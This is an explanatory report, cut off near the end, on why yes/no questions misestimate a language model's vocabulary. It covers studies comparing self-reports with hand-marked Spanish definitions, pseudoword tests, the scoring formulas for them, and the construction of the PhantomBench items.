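# Why yes/no questions overestimate what a language model knows, and how follow-up tests correct the estimate

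## What a yes/no question about knowledge measures

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and produces text in reply to text. People who build or study these models often want to measure how much a model knows, such as how many Spanish words or medical terms. The easiest method is to ask "Do you know X? Answer yes or no" about each item and count the yeses. Each answer is a *yes/no self-report*. The count can be too high or too low, because some models answer yes for words that they then define incorrectly, and some answer no for words that they define correctly.

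A language model can say it knows a word and still get the meaning wrong. In *How Many Words Does ChatGPT Know?*, Martínez, Merino-Gómez and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT whether it knew the meaning of the Spanish word *lavacaras*. ChatGPT answered yes, translated the word as "face washer", and explained that it refers to a basin or sink for washing one's face. A *lavacaras* is actually a flatterer. The online dictionary Vocabulary.com lists the word under *zalamero*, among the Spanish words for a person who tries to please someone for personal advantage.

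ChatGPT's answer derived *lavacaras* from *lavar* (to wash) and *caras* (faces). Spanish forms many nouns this way, and the literal reading is often right. A *lavaojos* is a small vessel for washing the eye. In Chile, a *lavacopas* (*copas* are cups) is a dishwasher or a sink for dishes, according to *"lavacopas" meaning in Spanish*, a page of the dictionary site Kaikki. A person who knew some Spanish but had never met *lavacaras* might well guess "washbasin" too. The guess is wrong because the word has a figurative sense that its parts don't convey.

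Another Kaikki page, *"lavacara" meaning in Spanish*, records a separate Andean word, *lavacara*, which does mean "washbasin" and has the plural *lavacaras*. So ChatGPT may have worked out its meaning from the parts of the word, as Martínez and colleagues suspected, or it may have drawn on texts that use the regional word. We can't tell which from the answer. Either way, ChatGPT missed the meaning "flatterer", though a marker who had seen the Andean entry might have hesitated to mark the answer wrong.

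The wording of the answer did not reveal the error, and this remains typical of newer models. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge (a phrase signalling doubt). Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, 64.0% of the time compared with 40.2%, but that difference is too small to sort right answers from wrong ones, so somebody has to compare a definition with the correct one to find out whether it is wrong.

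### Why evaluators ask for one word

That comparison takes a lot of work when there are many words. A researcher can read a single reply about "dog" and see whether it describes a dog. Martínez and colleagues wanted to test a whole Spanish dictionary of more than 90,000 words, so they told ChatGPT to answer only yes or no. A very simple program can sort such replies. Definitions are harder to sort because the same meaning has many correct wordings. For example, a marker might reasonably accept both "one who flatters" and "a person who sucks up to the boss" for *lavacaras*, though the two share no important word. The team left the automatic checking of definitions to later work, and warned that their yes/no results would probably overestimate what ChatGPT knew.

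In *Open Source Conversational LLMs do not know most Spanish words*, Conde, González and colleagues (2024) asked twelve models to define each of 100 words and then to write sentences using it. They had to check 2,400 answers by hand, for a sample that was barely 0.1% of a large dictionary. They also asked the same models yes/no questions about the same words, because reliable self-reports would have made it easy to test the entire dictionary.

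Language teachers faced this trade-off long before chatbots. A checklist on which learners tick the words they know covers a lot of vocabulary in a few minutes, but learners may tick words they do not know.

### Four things that "knowing a word" can mean

Research on language learning commonly divides word knowledge into form, meaning and use, as *The effects of EFL wordlist and proficiency on vocabulary knowledge* describes. Form covers spelling and pronunciation, while use covers a word's grammar and the words that usually appear with it. A person or a model can claim to know a word without having any of these three kinds of knowledge.

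*Recognising the form* means telling that a string of letters is a word of the language. The Wortschatztest, a German vocabulary test, measures little more than this. It has 42 lines, each with one real word and five invented ones, and the test-taker marks the real one. *Age-Related Differences in Lexical Access Relate to Speech Recognition in Noise*, a study that used the test, points out that a person can score well without knowing what the words mean. The study also used a picture test, in which participants heard a word and chose the matching picture from four. The wrong pictures were close to the right one in meaning, so recognising the sound of the word was not enough.

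ChatGPT failed to give the meaning of *lavacaras*. When vocabulary researchers count the words a person knows, they usually mean words whose meaning the person can give.

*Using the word properly* is a further step. A model may define a word correctly but misuse it, or use it correctly but define it wrongly. Conde and colleagues found that Bloomz-7b1 defined *tundidor* as a shy person and then wrote sentences in which it was a type of machine. Mistral-7b defined *sagum* as long hair but used it for a piece of cloth. Such mismatches were frequent in all twelve models. The model with the best definitions, Mixtral-8x7b, gave a valid meaning for 66 of the 100 words but used only 17 of them correctly. These were open models from early 2024 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

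Of the four, a yes/no answer records only *claiming to know the word*. The form for language learners in *Using a modified version of the Vocabulary Knowledge Scale* (Brown, 2008) illustrates this. Learners tick one of four boxes for each word: never seen it; seen it but don't know what it means; know what it means but not sure how to use it; know what it means and can use it in a sentence. The boxes mention form, meaning and use, yet a learner can tick the highest one without writing a sentence. This matters less in a study aid, where learners who exaggerate mainly mislead themselves, than when someone else relies on the total.

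However a yes/no question is worded, the model's reply is a claim without evidence. Conde and colleagues asked models one question about meaning, "Do you know the meaning of the word?", and two closer to form, "Does the word exist in Spanish?" and "Is the word valid in Spanish?"

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes a language model's basic operation as generating statistically likely continuations of a piece of text. On this description, a model that receives the question "Do you know the meaning of *lavacaras*? Answer yes or no" produces whichever word is likely to follow, without looking up *lavacaras* in a stored list. Telling the model to answer only if it knows does not add a lookup step. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to give the date only if it knew. Three attempts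 produced three different dates, all wrong.

A model may still have something like a vocabulary. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and a long word may take several. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) proposes that models learn during training to bind such groups of tokens into single units of meaning, for words like "northeastern" and names like "Neil Young". If so, having a unit for a word would help a model handle that word in a text, but would not by itself make its answer to "Do you know this word?" accurate.

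Shanahan doubts that "know" applies to a bare language model in the full human sense, though he accepts it as a convenient shorthand. Evaluators don't have to settle that question if they define knowledge by performance. *KoAGE* (2026), a study of newly coined Korean words, judges a model's knowledge by its definitions, not its self-reports. It counts a word as unknown to a model if the model, given only the word, defines it wrongly or declines to define it.

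### Setting the claim against the result

A *follow-up test* is a second question that checks a "yes" answer by having the model demonstrate the knowledge, usually by defining the word. A person or another language model, called a *judge model*, marks the reply by comparing it with a *reference definition*, which is a dictionary entry or other trusted text. If a judge model does the marking, the evaluators can estimate how often it errs by marking a random sample of the answers by hand, which is called a *spot check*.

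*Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) tested whether models could define words from the dialect of the German city of Mainz. A judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, compared each definition with a dialect dictionary and accepted it if it matched any of the listed senses. The researchers checked 100 of these verdicts themselves and agreed with all 50 rejections in that sample.

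A follow-up test divides the items in two, those the model passes and those it fails. The self-reports divide them in two as well. Together they make a table with four cells, filled in here with invented numbers for a model and 100 words:

| | Passes the follow-up test | Fails the follow-up test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answers yes** | 60 | 15 (*false yeses*) | 75 |
| **Answers no** | 5 (*false noes*) | 20 | 25 |
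| **Total** | 65 | 35 | 100 |

A *false yes* is an item on which the model answers yes but fails the follow-up test, as ChatGPT did with *lavacaras*. A *false no* is an item on which the model answers no but passes the test.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, drew a similar table for questions of general knowledge, with labels such as "known knowns" and "unknown unknowns". In their version the model either answered a question or refused it, and an attempt to answer counted as a yes. They usually counted the model as knowing an answer only if it was correct in ten out of ten attempts. A looser rule would have moved some questions from the "fail" column to the "pass" column without any change in the model, and the same is true of any follow-up test for words.

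In the invented example the model answers yes 75 times but can define only 65 words, so the count of yeses is too high by 10. The 60 words that the model both claims and defines appear in both totals and cancel out, which leaves a simple rule:

error in the count = false yeses − false noes = 15 − 5 = 10

The count is therefore too high only when false yeses outnumber false noes. Suppose another model also answers yes 75 times, but with 5 false yeses and 15 false noes. It can define 85 words, so the count is too low by 10. With 10 errors of each kind, the count would be exactly right, even though the model would have answered wrongly for 20 of the 100 words. Those errors would matter to someone who wants a list of the words the model can be trusted to define, though perhaps not to someone who wants only the size of its vocabulary.

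Checking only the yeses cannot establish that a count is too high, because false noes may offset the false yeses. Martínez and colleagues did this kind of check by hand. They took a random sample of 100 words, looked at the meanings ChatGPT gave when it answered yes, and found five wrong ones, including its meaning for *lavacaras*. Their warning about overestimation is reasonable, but it assumes that ChatGPT gave few false noes, which the check was not designed to find. Tests with *pseudowords*, invented strings that look like words of the language but have no meaning in it, have the same limit. They compare the *hit rate*, the share of real items to which a model answers yes, with the *false-alarm rate*, the share of invented items to which it answers yes. No is always the right answer to a pseudoword, so pseudowords can reveal only false yeses.

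A model may know an item even when it gives an *abstention*, an answer saying that it does not know or that the item does not seem to exist. Martínez and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a sentence containing *destripaterrones*, a word that occurs in *Don Quixote*, and ChatGPT refused, saying that it did not know the word. That may have been true, but the refusal included no definition to check, and only a further request for one could have shown whether ChatGPT knew the word.

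Conde and colleagues avoided this difficulty by asking every model to define every word, regardless of its yes/no answers. One model, Google's Gemma-7b, answered no to all 100 words, so counting its yeses would have put its vocabulary at zero, but it gave valid definitions for 20 of them.

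## Yes/no answers compared with hand-marked definitions

Two teams with some members in common have compared yes/no self-reports with definitions marked by hand. Martínez and colleagues tested ChatGPT this way in 2023, as a quick check on a much larger test. Conde and colleagues made a more thorough comparison in early 2024, using twelve open models (models that anyone can download and run). The models are now several generations old, but the studies still show how counting yeses can go wrong.

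### ChatGPT and the Spanish dictionary

Martínez and colleagues built a program called ChatWords to ask ChatGPT the same questions about every word in a list. Their main list came from the standard reference dictionary for Spanish, published by the Real Academia Española (RAE). They kept one form of each word, such as the infinitive of a verb, because a Spanish verb has about 80 forms. This left 91,168 words. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and set its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero.

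ChatWords asked four questions about each word, in English, and told the model to answer yes or no:

- Do you know the meaning of the word in Spanish?
- Is it a correct word in Spanish?
- Is it a valid word in Spanish?
- Is it in the RAE dictionary?

When asked whether it knew a word's meaning, ChatGPT answered yes for about 80% of the words. It answered yes to each of the other three questions for only 40 to 50%. It answered yes to all four questions for 35% of the words and no to all four for about 17.5%. Counting yeses to the question about meaning would put ChatGPT's vocabulary at about 73,000 words from this list, while requiring four yeses would put it at about 32,000.

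All the words came from the RAE dictionary, so the right answer to the dictionary question was always yes, but ChatGPT got it wrong for more than half of them. Martínez and colleagues had expected this question to get the fewest yeses because it is the most specific. A person might also know a word and wrongly think the RAE leaves it out. It is harder to explain one of the most common combinations of answers, in which ChatGPT answered yes when asked if it knew what a word meant in Spanish, but no when asked if the word was correct, if it was valid and if it was in the dictionary.

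The questions with "correct" and "valid" checked consistency, because the two adjectives mean nearly the same thing. ChatGPT answered yes to them at slightly different rates, and for a small percentage of words it said yes to one and no to the other. Because the temperature was zero, the change of adjective probably caused these differences.

The team checked ChatGPT's replies for 100 random words by hand and found five wrong meanings. For this check, they left out the instruction to answer yes or no so that ChatGPT could include a definition. We therefore can't be sure that it would have given the same yes or no for those five words if asked for a one-word answer.

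Martínez and colleagues concluded that simple questions were good enough for an initial estimate. If all of ChatGPT's "no" answers were right, the true share of words it knew would be nearer 75% than 80%, an acceptable error for such a simple method. But they did not check the "no" answers. A sample of 100 words would have included about 20 of them, and if just six were wrong, the yes/no test would have underestimated how many words ChatGPT knew. Across the whole dictionary, ChatGPT answered "no" for roughly 18,000 words.

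Even the lower counts are high compared with a human vocabulary. Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that the average person recognises about 30,000 Spanish words, or a third of the dictionary. Javier Conde, who worked on both studies, cautioned in Language Magazine that some of the meanings ChatGPT gave were wrong and that it may not be as clever as it looks.

### Don Quixote with two versions of ChatGPT

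The team asked the same four questions about the 22,632 different words in *Don Quixote*, this time using both GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer GPT-4. When asked whether it knew a word's meaning, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered yes for about 90% of the words, a higher share than for the dictionary. This is unsurprising, since a novel contains most of a language's common words and relatively few of its rare ones.

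| Answers to the four questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to all four | 56.9% | 71.4% |
| No to all four | 11.3% | 12.7% |
| Some of each | 31.8% | 15.9% |

GPT-4 was more consistent than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its share of words with mixed answers was half as large. It answered yes less often to the question about meaning and more often to the other three. An evaluator would therefore have concluded that GPT-4 knew fewer words than GPT-3.5 Turbo if they had asked only about meaning, but more if they had asked only whether the words were valid.

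In the hand check, Martínez and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the meanings of 100 random words and found fewer false yeses than with GPT-3.5 Turbo, though they gave no figure. This is some reason to think that GPT-4 had become more careful, not that it knew fewer words, because a model that stops claiming to know words it can't define will say yes less often without having lost any vocabulary. The team judged that vocabulary had not improved significantly between the two versions. They may be right, but they were comparing counts of yeses, and the models evidently differed in how readily they said yes.

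### Twelve open models and 100 words

Conde and colleagues, including five of the six ChatWords researchers, had every model define every word, so they could check the "no" answers as well as the "yes" answers.

The team drew its 100 words at random from the *Diccionario del español actual*, which covers some 84,000 words in use since 1950 and leaves out the obsolete ones that the RAE keeps. The sample included common words such as *minuto* (minute), *corbata* (tie) and *ardilla* (squirrel), and rare ones such as *hipogino* and *salbanda*. The models had between 6 billion and 69 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The team asked all the questions in Spanish, turned off random variation in the models' answers, and ended each yes/no question with a request to be honest.

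An expert who had taught Spanish at universities for more than 20 years compared the definitions with the dictionary. The expert accepted a definition if it gave at least one of the dictionary's senses and no wrong ones. This rule is fairly strict, because a model got no credit for a right meaning if it also invented another.

Some failures are weak evidence that the model didn't know the word. Bertin-6b, a model adapted for Spanish, sometimes gave only a word's grammatical category and number of letters. For *speed*, which in Spanish refers to a drug, models gave the English meaning, "fast pace". If a model answered yes to *speed* and then gave this meaning, the test counted its yes as false, although the model plainly knew something about the word. The scores measure how often a model could produce an acceptable Spanish definition on request, so they may understate what the models knew.

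Even so, some of the scores are very low. Models generally failed more often on rarer words (the correlation between a word's frequency and the number of models that failed on it was −0.47), but eight of the twelve models also failed to define *minuto*, the most frequent word in the sample.

The next table gives the number of words each model defined correctly and the accuracy of its answers to the three yes/no questions. A yes counted as accurate if the model had defined the word correctly, and a no if it had not. The last column, added here for comparison, gives the accuracy each model would have had if it had answered no for every word.

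| Model | Words defined (of 100) | "Do you know the meaning?" | "Does the word exist?" | "Is the word valid?" | No to every word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7b | 66 | 38% | 39% | 38% | 34% |
| SOLAR-10.7b | 59 | 56% | 48% | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral-7b | 51 | 53% | 66% | 74% | 49% |
| Llama-2-70b | 50 | 52% | 62% | 54% | 50% |
| Llama-2-13b | 46 | 56% | 53% | 54% | 54% |
| Yi-34b | 45 | 39% | 51% | 59% | 55% |
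| Llama-2-7b | 42 | 60% | 64% | 67% | 58% |
| FLOR-6.3b | 39 | 66% | 62% | 61% | 61% |
| Bloomz-7b1 | 38 | 38% | 38% | 38% | 62% |
| Yi-6b | 27 | 48% | 73% | 75% | 73% |
| Gemma-7b | 20 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Bertin-6b | 19 | 81% | 77% | 19% | 81% |

The "exist" and "valid" columns measure how well a model's answer predicted a correct definition, not how often the answer was true. All 100 words are in the dictionary, so yes was always the true answer to both questions, but a model that truthfully said a word existed and could not define it still lost a point. An evaluator who wants a shortcut needs to know how well the yes/no answers predict correct definitions.

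### What the accuracy figures imply

Gemma-7b has some of the highest accuracy in the table, but its answers are the least informative because it answered no for every word. Those answers were correct for the 80 words it could not define. A model that can define few words can therefore get high accuracy by always answering no.

If a model says yes to every word, its accuracy equals the percentage of words it can define. Bloomz-7b1 defined 38 of the 100 words and scored 38% on all three questions, so it may have answered yes every time, though Conde and colleagues do not say that it did. It would also have scored 38% if it had said no to some words and exactly half of those noes had been accurate, but it would be a coincidence for that to happen on all three questions. Either way, 62 of its answers about meaning were wrong. At most 38 of these were false noes, because it defined only 38 words,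 so at least 24 were false yeses. If it did say yes to every word, all 62 were false yeses.

Bertin-6b defined 19 of the 100 words. It seems to have answered no to every word on the question about meaning, which would explain its 81% accuracy, and yes to every word on the question about validity, which would explain its 19%. The paper gives some support for the first inference. It says that the models with the highest accuracy, such as Gemma, answered no throughout, and Bertin's 81% is the highest figure in the table. If both inferences are right, counting Bertin's yeses would have put its vocabulary at zero words on the first question and all 100 on the second.

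Mixtral-8x7b was the best at defining words but one of the worst at reporting whether it could. Only 38 of its 100 yes/no answers about meaning were accurate, so it said yes to at most 38 of the 66 words it defined correctly and no to at least 28. The true number of false noes was probably much higher, because exactly 28 would require Mixtral to have also said yes to all 34 words it could not define, which would be strange. More likely, it said no to nearly everything. For example, if it had said yes to four words it could define and no to the other 96, it would also have scored 38%, and 62 of its 96 noes would have been false.

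Yi-34b must have made both kinds of error on the question about meaning, which it answered wrongly for 61 words. It had defined 45 words, so at most 45 of the wrong answers were false noes and at least 16 were false yeses. It had failed to define 55, so at most 55 were false yeses and at least six were false noes. The smaller Yi-6b must have given at least 25 false yeses.

The yes/no answers were thus unreliable in both directions. Subtracting a little from the count of yeses, as ChatGPT's five wrong definitions might suggest, would have made the estimate for Gemma worse, because its count needed to go up by 20.

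On the question about meaning, most models' answers were no more accurate than simply assuming that the model knew every word or that it knew none, whichever was closer to the truth. This assumption was more accurate than the model's own answers for five of the twelve models, and equally accurate for Gemma and Bertin. The other five models' answers were more accurate than the assumption, but only by two words in 100 for four of them and by five for FLOR-6.3b, differences small enough that they could easily be luck.

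Larger models in the same family defined more words, but their yes/no answers about meaning became less accurate. The three Llama-2 models defined 42, 46 and 50 words as they grew, while their accuracy fell from 60% to 56% and then 52%. Between Mistral-7b and the larger Mixtral, definitions rose from 51 to 66 and accuracy fell from 53% to 38%. This pattern would be expected if the models answered no for most words regardless of what they knew, because each newly learned word would make a previously correct no wrong. The scores fit this explanation closely, with all three Llama-2 models two points above a model that always answers no, and both Mistral models four points above. The explanation is still an inference, since other mixtures of yes and no answers could produce the same scores. If it is right, counting yes answers would have missed most of the improvement.

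Readers can check all these inferences against the team's dataset, *Open Source Conversational LLMs knowledge about Spanish words (100 words)* (2023), which contains the models' individual answers and the expert's marks. The 2023 date is presumably a mistake for 2024, when Gemma came out. The table's figures come from the preprint of March 2024. A revised version, *Open Conversational LLMs do not know most Spanish words* (2024), appeared that September in the journal *Procesamiento del Lenguaje Natural*, with the same conclusions about the models' vocabulary in its abstract.

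### Whether a better question would have helped

One model, Mistral-7b, did give useful answers. When it was asked whether a word was valid, its answers scored 74% as a predictor of whether it could define the word, well above the 51% for a blind guess. Its answers about whether it knew the meaning scored only 53%.

However, an evaluator could not have relied on that. Asking about validity instead of meaning lowered SOLAR's accuracy from 56% to 48% and Bertin's from 81% to 19%. Yi-6b's rose from 48% to 75%, but it would have scored 73% by answering no to every question. Conde and colleagues write that the differences between the prompts they tried were not large. This may be true of their requests for definitions, but it is hard to reconcile with these figures.

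The team had also hoped that asking three questions about each word might expose errors, since contradictory answers can't all be right. Gemma's answers never contradicted each other, and Bloomz's apparently didn't either, but both models were wrong about many words. The team concluded that yes/no questions could not replace marked definitions in a large test. Having ChatGPT mark the definitions gave better but uneven results.

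### How far the results reach

A hundred words is a small sample, and with only one marker, we can't tell how often a second expert would have disagreed. The choice of Spanish also matters. Conde and colleagues note that Spanish made up only 0.11% of Llama-2's training text, and many of the models switched to English when they answered. A model that knows a language better might also judge its own vocabulary better, or it might just say yes more often, but neither study tested a second language.

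Compression is another possible complication. To fit the largest models onto a single graphics processor, Conde and colleagues stored each parameter of Mixtral and Llama-2-70b in 4 bits instead of the usual 16 or 32, which can damage what a model has learned. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) measured this damage in *Saying, Not Knowing*, using 429 rare English words and 27 models of up to 14 billion parameters. With one common 4-bit format, every model of at least 1 billion parameters defined the words about as well as it had before compression. Serious losses appeared at around 2.6 bits, mainly in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. At that level, one small model answered that *dirge* was not a recognised English word, although the full version had correctly defined it as a mournful song.

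These results make it unlikely that compression accounts for many of the 34 words that Mixtral failed to define. However, some other 4-bit formats reduced performance by a few per cent, and Singh and colleagues tested neither Spanish nor models as large as Mixtral. They also did not test whether models say they know a word, so compression might still have affected the yes/no answers.

### Studies of newer models

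Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison by Conde and colleagues with models released in 2025 or 2026. Recent vocabulary studies tend to skip the yes/no question and ask only for definitions. In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, twelve open models, most of them newer than those in the Spanish study, correctly defined an average of 87% of a set of English words but only 4% of words from the Mainz dialect. In *KoNeoBench*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, most of them released between 2024 and 2026, on Korean words coined since 2020. Average scores on most of their tasks, which included writing definitions, were between about 30 and 50 out of 100. Newer models still cannot define many words and could in principle falsely claim to know them, but these studies don't show whether they do.

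Researchers still use yes/no questions about words, but not always to ask a model whether it knows a word. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) asks models whether people in a given country typically use a word, such as *carro* or *coche* for a car. Because the question is about speakers, a researcher can mark the answer against survey data without asking the model to define anything.

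The closest recent work, *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reversed the task by giving models a definition and asking for the word. It tested six open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, which date from 2024. When a model failed in all 21 attempts, the researchers tested whether it could pick the word out of four options. Models recognised the word in about 11 of every 12 such failures in English and about 5 of every 6 in Chinese.

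Xia and colleagues also let the models report whether they knew a word. A model could give the word, say that it knew the word but couldn't retrieve it, or say that it did not know it. These reports did not distinguish the words a model could recognise from those it could not. For example, Qwen2.5-72B had to name the belief that a country should manage its international relations without consulting others. It answered "isolationism" 21 times, yet it chose the correct word, "unilateralism", from the four options in every order the researchers tried. Given the first letter, *u*, it produced the word in all 20 attempts. But when the researchers told it that "isolationism" was wrong and let it report whether it knew the word, it said that it did not.

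That looks much like a false no, though picking the right option is weaker evidence than writing a definition. When the researchers replaced the right word with a plausible wrong one, models chose the wrong one 28 to 41% of the time, so they probably guessed some of their correct answers from the definition. The models were also reporting on a word they had not yet found, whereas a model asked "Do you know the word *unilateralism*?" is given the word.

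## Tests with words and terms that do not exist

Language testers have long checked self-reports by mixing pseudowords in with the real words. Every yes to a pseudoword is an overclaim, and a short program can count the overclaims, which takes less work than marking definitions.

### The control in human vocabulary tests

Meara and Buxton (1987), in *An alternative to multiple choice vocabulary tests*, tested people learning English with a checklist of real and imaginary words. They wanted to estimate the size of a learner's whole vocabulary. A multiple-choice exam with 25 questions samples only one word in 400 from a vocabulary of 10,000, but a checklist can cover far more because learners get through about a word a second. They gave 100 learners at an English college a list of 60 real words and 40 imaginary ones, and allowed for overclaiming by marking down anyone who claimed to know the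 imaginary ones. The idea came from research on native speakers in the 1970s.

The scores agreed fairly well with those from a multiple-choice vocabulary test (the correlation was 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Twenty-six of the learners sat a public English exam soon afterwards, and the checklist correctly predicted the results of 21 of them. The multiple-choice test predicted the results less well, even though the exam had a multiple-choice vocabulary section. This is good evidence that the checklist can rank learners, but it doesn't show that a learner who ticked a particular word knew what it meant.

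The format became popular with psychologists after 2012, when an English test called LexTALE came out. It has 40 words and 20 pseudowords and takes three to five minutes. *Lextale-Esp* (Izura, Cuetos and Brysbaert, 2014) introduced a Spanish version with 60 words and 30 pseudowords. A test-taker's score is the number of real words they tick minus twice the number of pseudowords they tick, so anyone who ticks everything gets zero. Native speakers averaged 53.9 points out of 60, and learners averaged 11.9.

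Good pseudowords are hard to make. People can pass the test without knowing what the real words mean if the pseudowords are too easy to spot, but pseudowords that are too hard can mislead the people who know most. For example, a native speaker who knows *adhesivo* (adhesive) but is unsure of its spelling may accept *adesivo*, while a learner who has never met the word has little reason to. Izura and colleagues began with 90 pseudowords and kept the 30 that best separated strong test-takers from weak ones. They dropped *botezar* because strong test-takers accepted it more often than weak ones did.

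### Seven language models on the same tests

Martínez, Conde and colleagues gave both tests to seven models available in October 2023 and published the results in PLOS ONE in December 2024, in *Establishing vocabulary tests as a benchmark for evaluating large language models*. They asked about each item separately, in English, using the question "Is X an existing word in Spanish?" or the same question about English, and told the models to answer yes or no.

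The models did well in English. GPT-4 made no mistakes, and no model accepted more than three of the 20 pseudowords. In Spanish, every model accepted at least 58 of the 60 real words, but most of them accepted many of the pseudowords too. Two of the 30 pseudowords, *vegada* and *capillo*, turned out to be in some Spanish dictionaries, so the researchers counted only the other 28.

The table gives the Spanish results, with *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. The next part explains the two score columns, which were calculated for this report. The last column comes from a separate test in the same study, in which the models chose the meanings of 80 other Spanish words from four options each.

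| Model | Real words accepted (*h*) | Pseudowords accepted (*f*) | *h* − *f* | (*h* − *f*)/(1 − *f*) | Right meaning chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 | 1.00 | 95% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 32% | 0.65 | 0.95 | 94% |
| Llama-2-13b | 97% | 39% | 0.57 | 0.95 | 76% |
| PaLM 2 | 100% | 54% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 96% |
| Llama-2-70b | 100% | 86% | 0.14 | 1.00 | 61% |
| Llama-2-7b | 97% | 93% | 0.04 | 0.53 | 74% |
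| Mistral-7b | 100% | 100% | 0.00 | undefined | 69% |

Mistral-7b accepted every real Spanish word and every pseudoword, so a test with only real words would have given it a perfect score. When the researchers asked what the words meant, models readily supplied meanings and translations for the pseudowords. Even GPT-4 did this for 18% of them.

That 18% is only five pseudowords out of 28. If the 28 were a random sample of possible pseudowords, GPT-4's true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 36%. Testers usually include fewer pseudowords than real words, and Meara warns in *Scoring a YES/NO vocabulary test* that this gives only a rough false-alarm rate. Meara also found that people's false alarms fall mostly on a few pseudowords, so the rate depends a good deal on which ones the tester chooses.

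Results also depend on the question. Izura and colleagues told people that only some of the items were real and that they would lose points for errors. The models got no such warning, so it is a little unfair to compare GPT-4's score of about 49 out of 60 with the native speakers' 53.9. Conde and colleagues asked in Spanish whether each word existed and requested an honest answer. Mistral-7b did not say yes to everything in that study. Its accuracy was 66%, while answering yes every time would have given it 51%. The two studies may have used different releases of the model, but the contrast suggests that a false-alarm rate measured with one question may not hold for another.

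### Two scoring rules and what they assume

To estimate a vocabulary, testers have to lower the hit rate to allow for overclaiming. The simplest way is to subtract the false-alarm rate, which gives *h* − *f*. Izura and colleagues do this on a 60-point scale. Meara and Buxton instead used (*h* − *f*)/(1 − *f*), often called the correction for guessing.

The correction for guessing assumes that test-takers say yes to every word they know. It also assumes that they say yes to unknown real words exactly as often as to pseudowords, which means at the rate *f*. If they know a share *k* of the real words, their hit rate will be

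*h* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*f*

and solving this for *k* gives the formula.

Plain subtraction gives the share of known words under different assumptions. Suppose that test-takers recognise a share *k* of the real words as real and the same share of the pseudowords as invented, and that they guess on everything else, saying yes at some rate *g*. Then

*h* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g* and *f* = (1 − *k*)*g*

so *h* − *f* = *k*.

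The choice matters a lot for Llama-2-13b, which accepted 58 of the 60 real words and 11 of the 28 pseudowords. Subtraction implies that it knew 57% of the real words, or about 34, and said yes to 92% of the items it had to guess. The correction for guessing implies that it knew 95%, or about 57, and said yes to 39% of the items it had to guess. Both accounts fit the model's answers perfectly, so we can't tell from the answers which is right.

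The correction for guessing has a further problem with models that accept every real word. When *h* is 1, the formula gives 1 for any *f* below 1, so GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama-2-70b all get full marks, although they accepted 18%, 54% and 86% of the pseudowords. The reasoning is that a model that did not know all the words would have said no to some of them. This is fairly convincing for GPT-4 but weak for Llama-2-70b. If Llama-2-70b had not known ten of the 60 words and had said yes to each with a probability of 86%, it would still have accepted all ten about one time in five. For Mistral-7b, which said yes to everything, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. This is reasonable, since its answers give no information about which words it knows.

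Mistral-7b's score of zero by subtraction is misleading in another way. The model chose the right meaning for 69% of the words in the multiple-choice test, where guessing would have got about 25%, so it evidently knew a fair amount of Spanish. PaLM 2 scored highest on that test but came fourth by subtraction. The multiple-choice questions used different words and included an example sentence, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, subtraction seems to have measured how readily the models said yes at least as much as their vocabulary.

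A model that always says no, as Gemma-7b did, has the same problem. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both zero, so both formulas give it a score of zero, no matter how many of the words it can define.

Meara proposed a more elaborate measure, Δm. It uses *h* and *f* to estimate how well a test-taker can tell real words from pseudowords, then calculates the hit rate that would show the same ability if there were no false alarms. In one of Meara's examples, a learner accepts 90% of the real words and 25% of the pseudowords on a test that represents a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Δm gives an estimate of about 585 known words, compared with 650 from subtraction and 867 from the correction for guessing.

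Research on human learners has not settled which formula to use. Beeckmans and others, who evaluated the yes/no format in 2001 with French-speaking learners of Dutch, distinguished discrete models from continuous ones. In a discrete model, a person either knows a word or guesses. In a continuous model, words are more or less familiar, and each person has a threshold for saying yes. Continuous formulas allow for a person's general readiness to say yes, but they need further assumptions. Stubbe and Stewart (2012) point out that earlier research found little evidence that the formulas work. They suggest estimating statistically how much weight to give the claimed words and the claimed pseudowords. This requires test-takers whose real knowledge another test has measured. With language models, that would mean marking definitions again, which pseudowords were supposed to make unnecessary.

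None of these formulas can show that a model knows what a real word means. Martínez and colleagues asked only whether each word existed, and Izura and colleagues told people to tick words they were convinced were Spanish even if they could not give the precise meaning. A spelling checker that contained all 60 words and none of the pseudowords would score 1 by either rule, although it stores no meanings. ChatGPT's yes to *lavacaras* would count as a hit, even though it defined the word wrongly.

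### How PhantomBench invents its terms

Pseudoword tests for people are short because people get tired. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), which was built for language models, is much larger. It contains 62,411 items that do not exist, of which 36,901 are technical terms and 25,510 are names of things such as festivals, elections and accidents.

To make a term, their program first cut up real words from medicine, science and law and joined the pieces. For example, *enteric* and *macromolecule* became *entermolecule*. It then replaced half the words in a real term with words from a pool of these real and blended words, so *nuclear chemistry* became *entermolecule chemistry*. To make a name, it joined a common pattern to a rarer word or phrase from names of the same type, as in *Battle for Wagner*.

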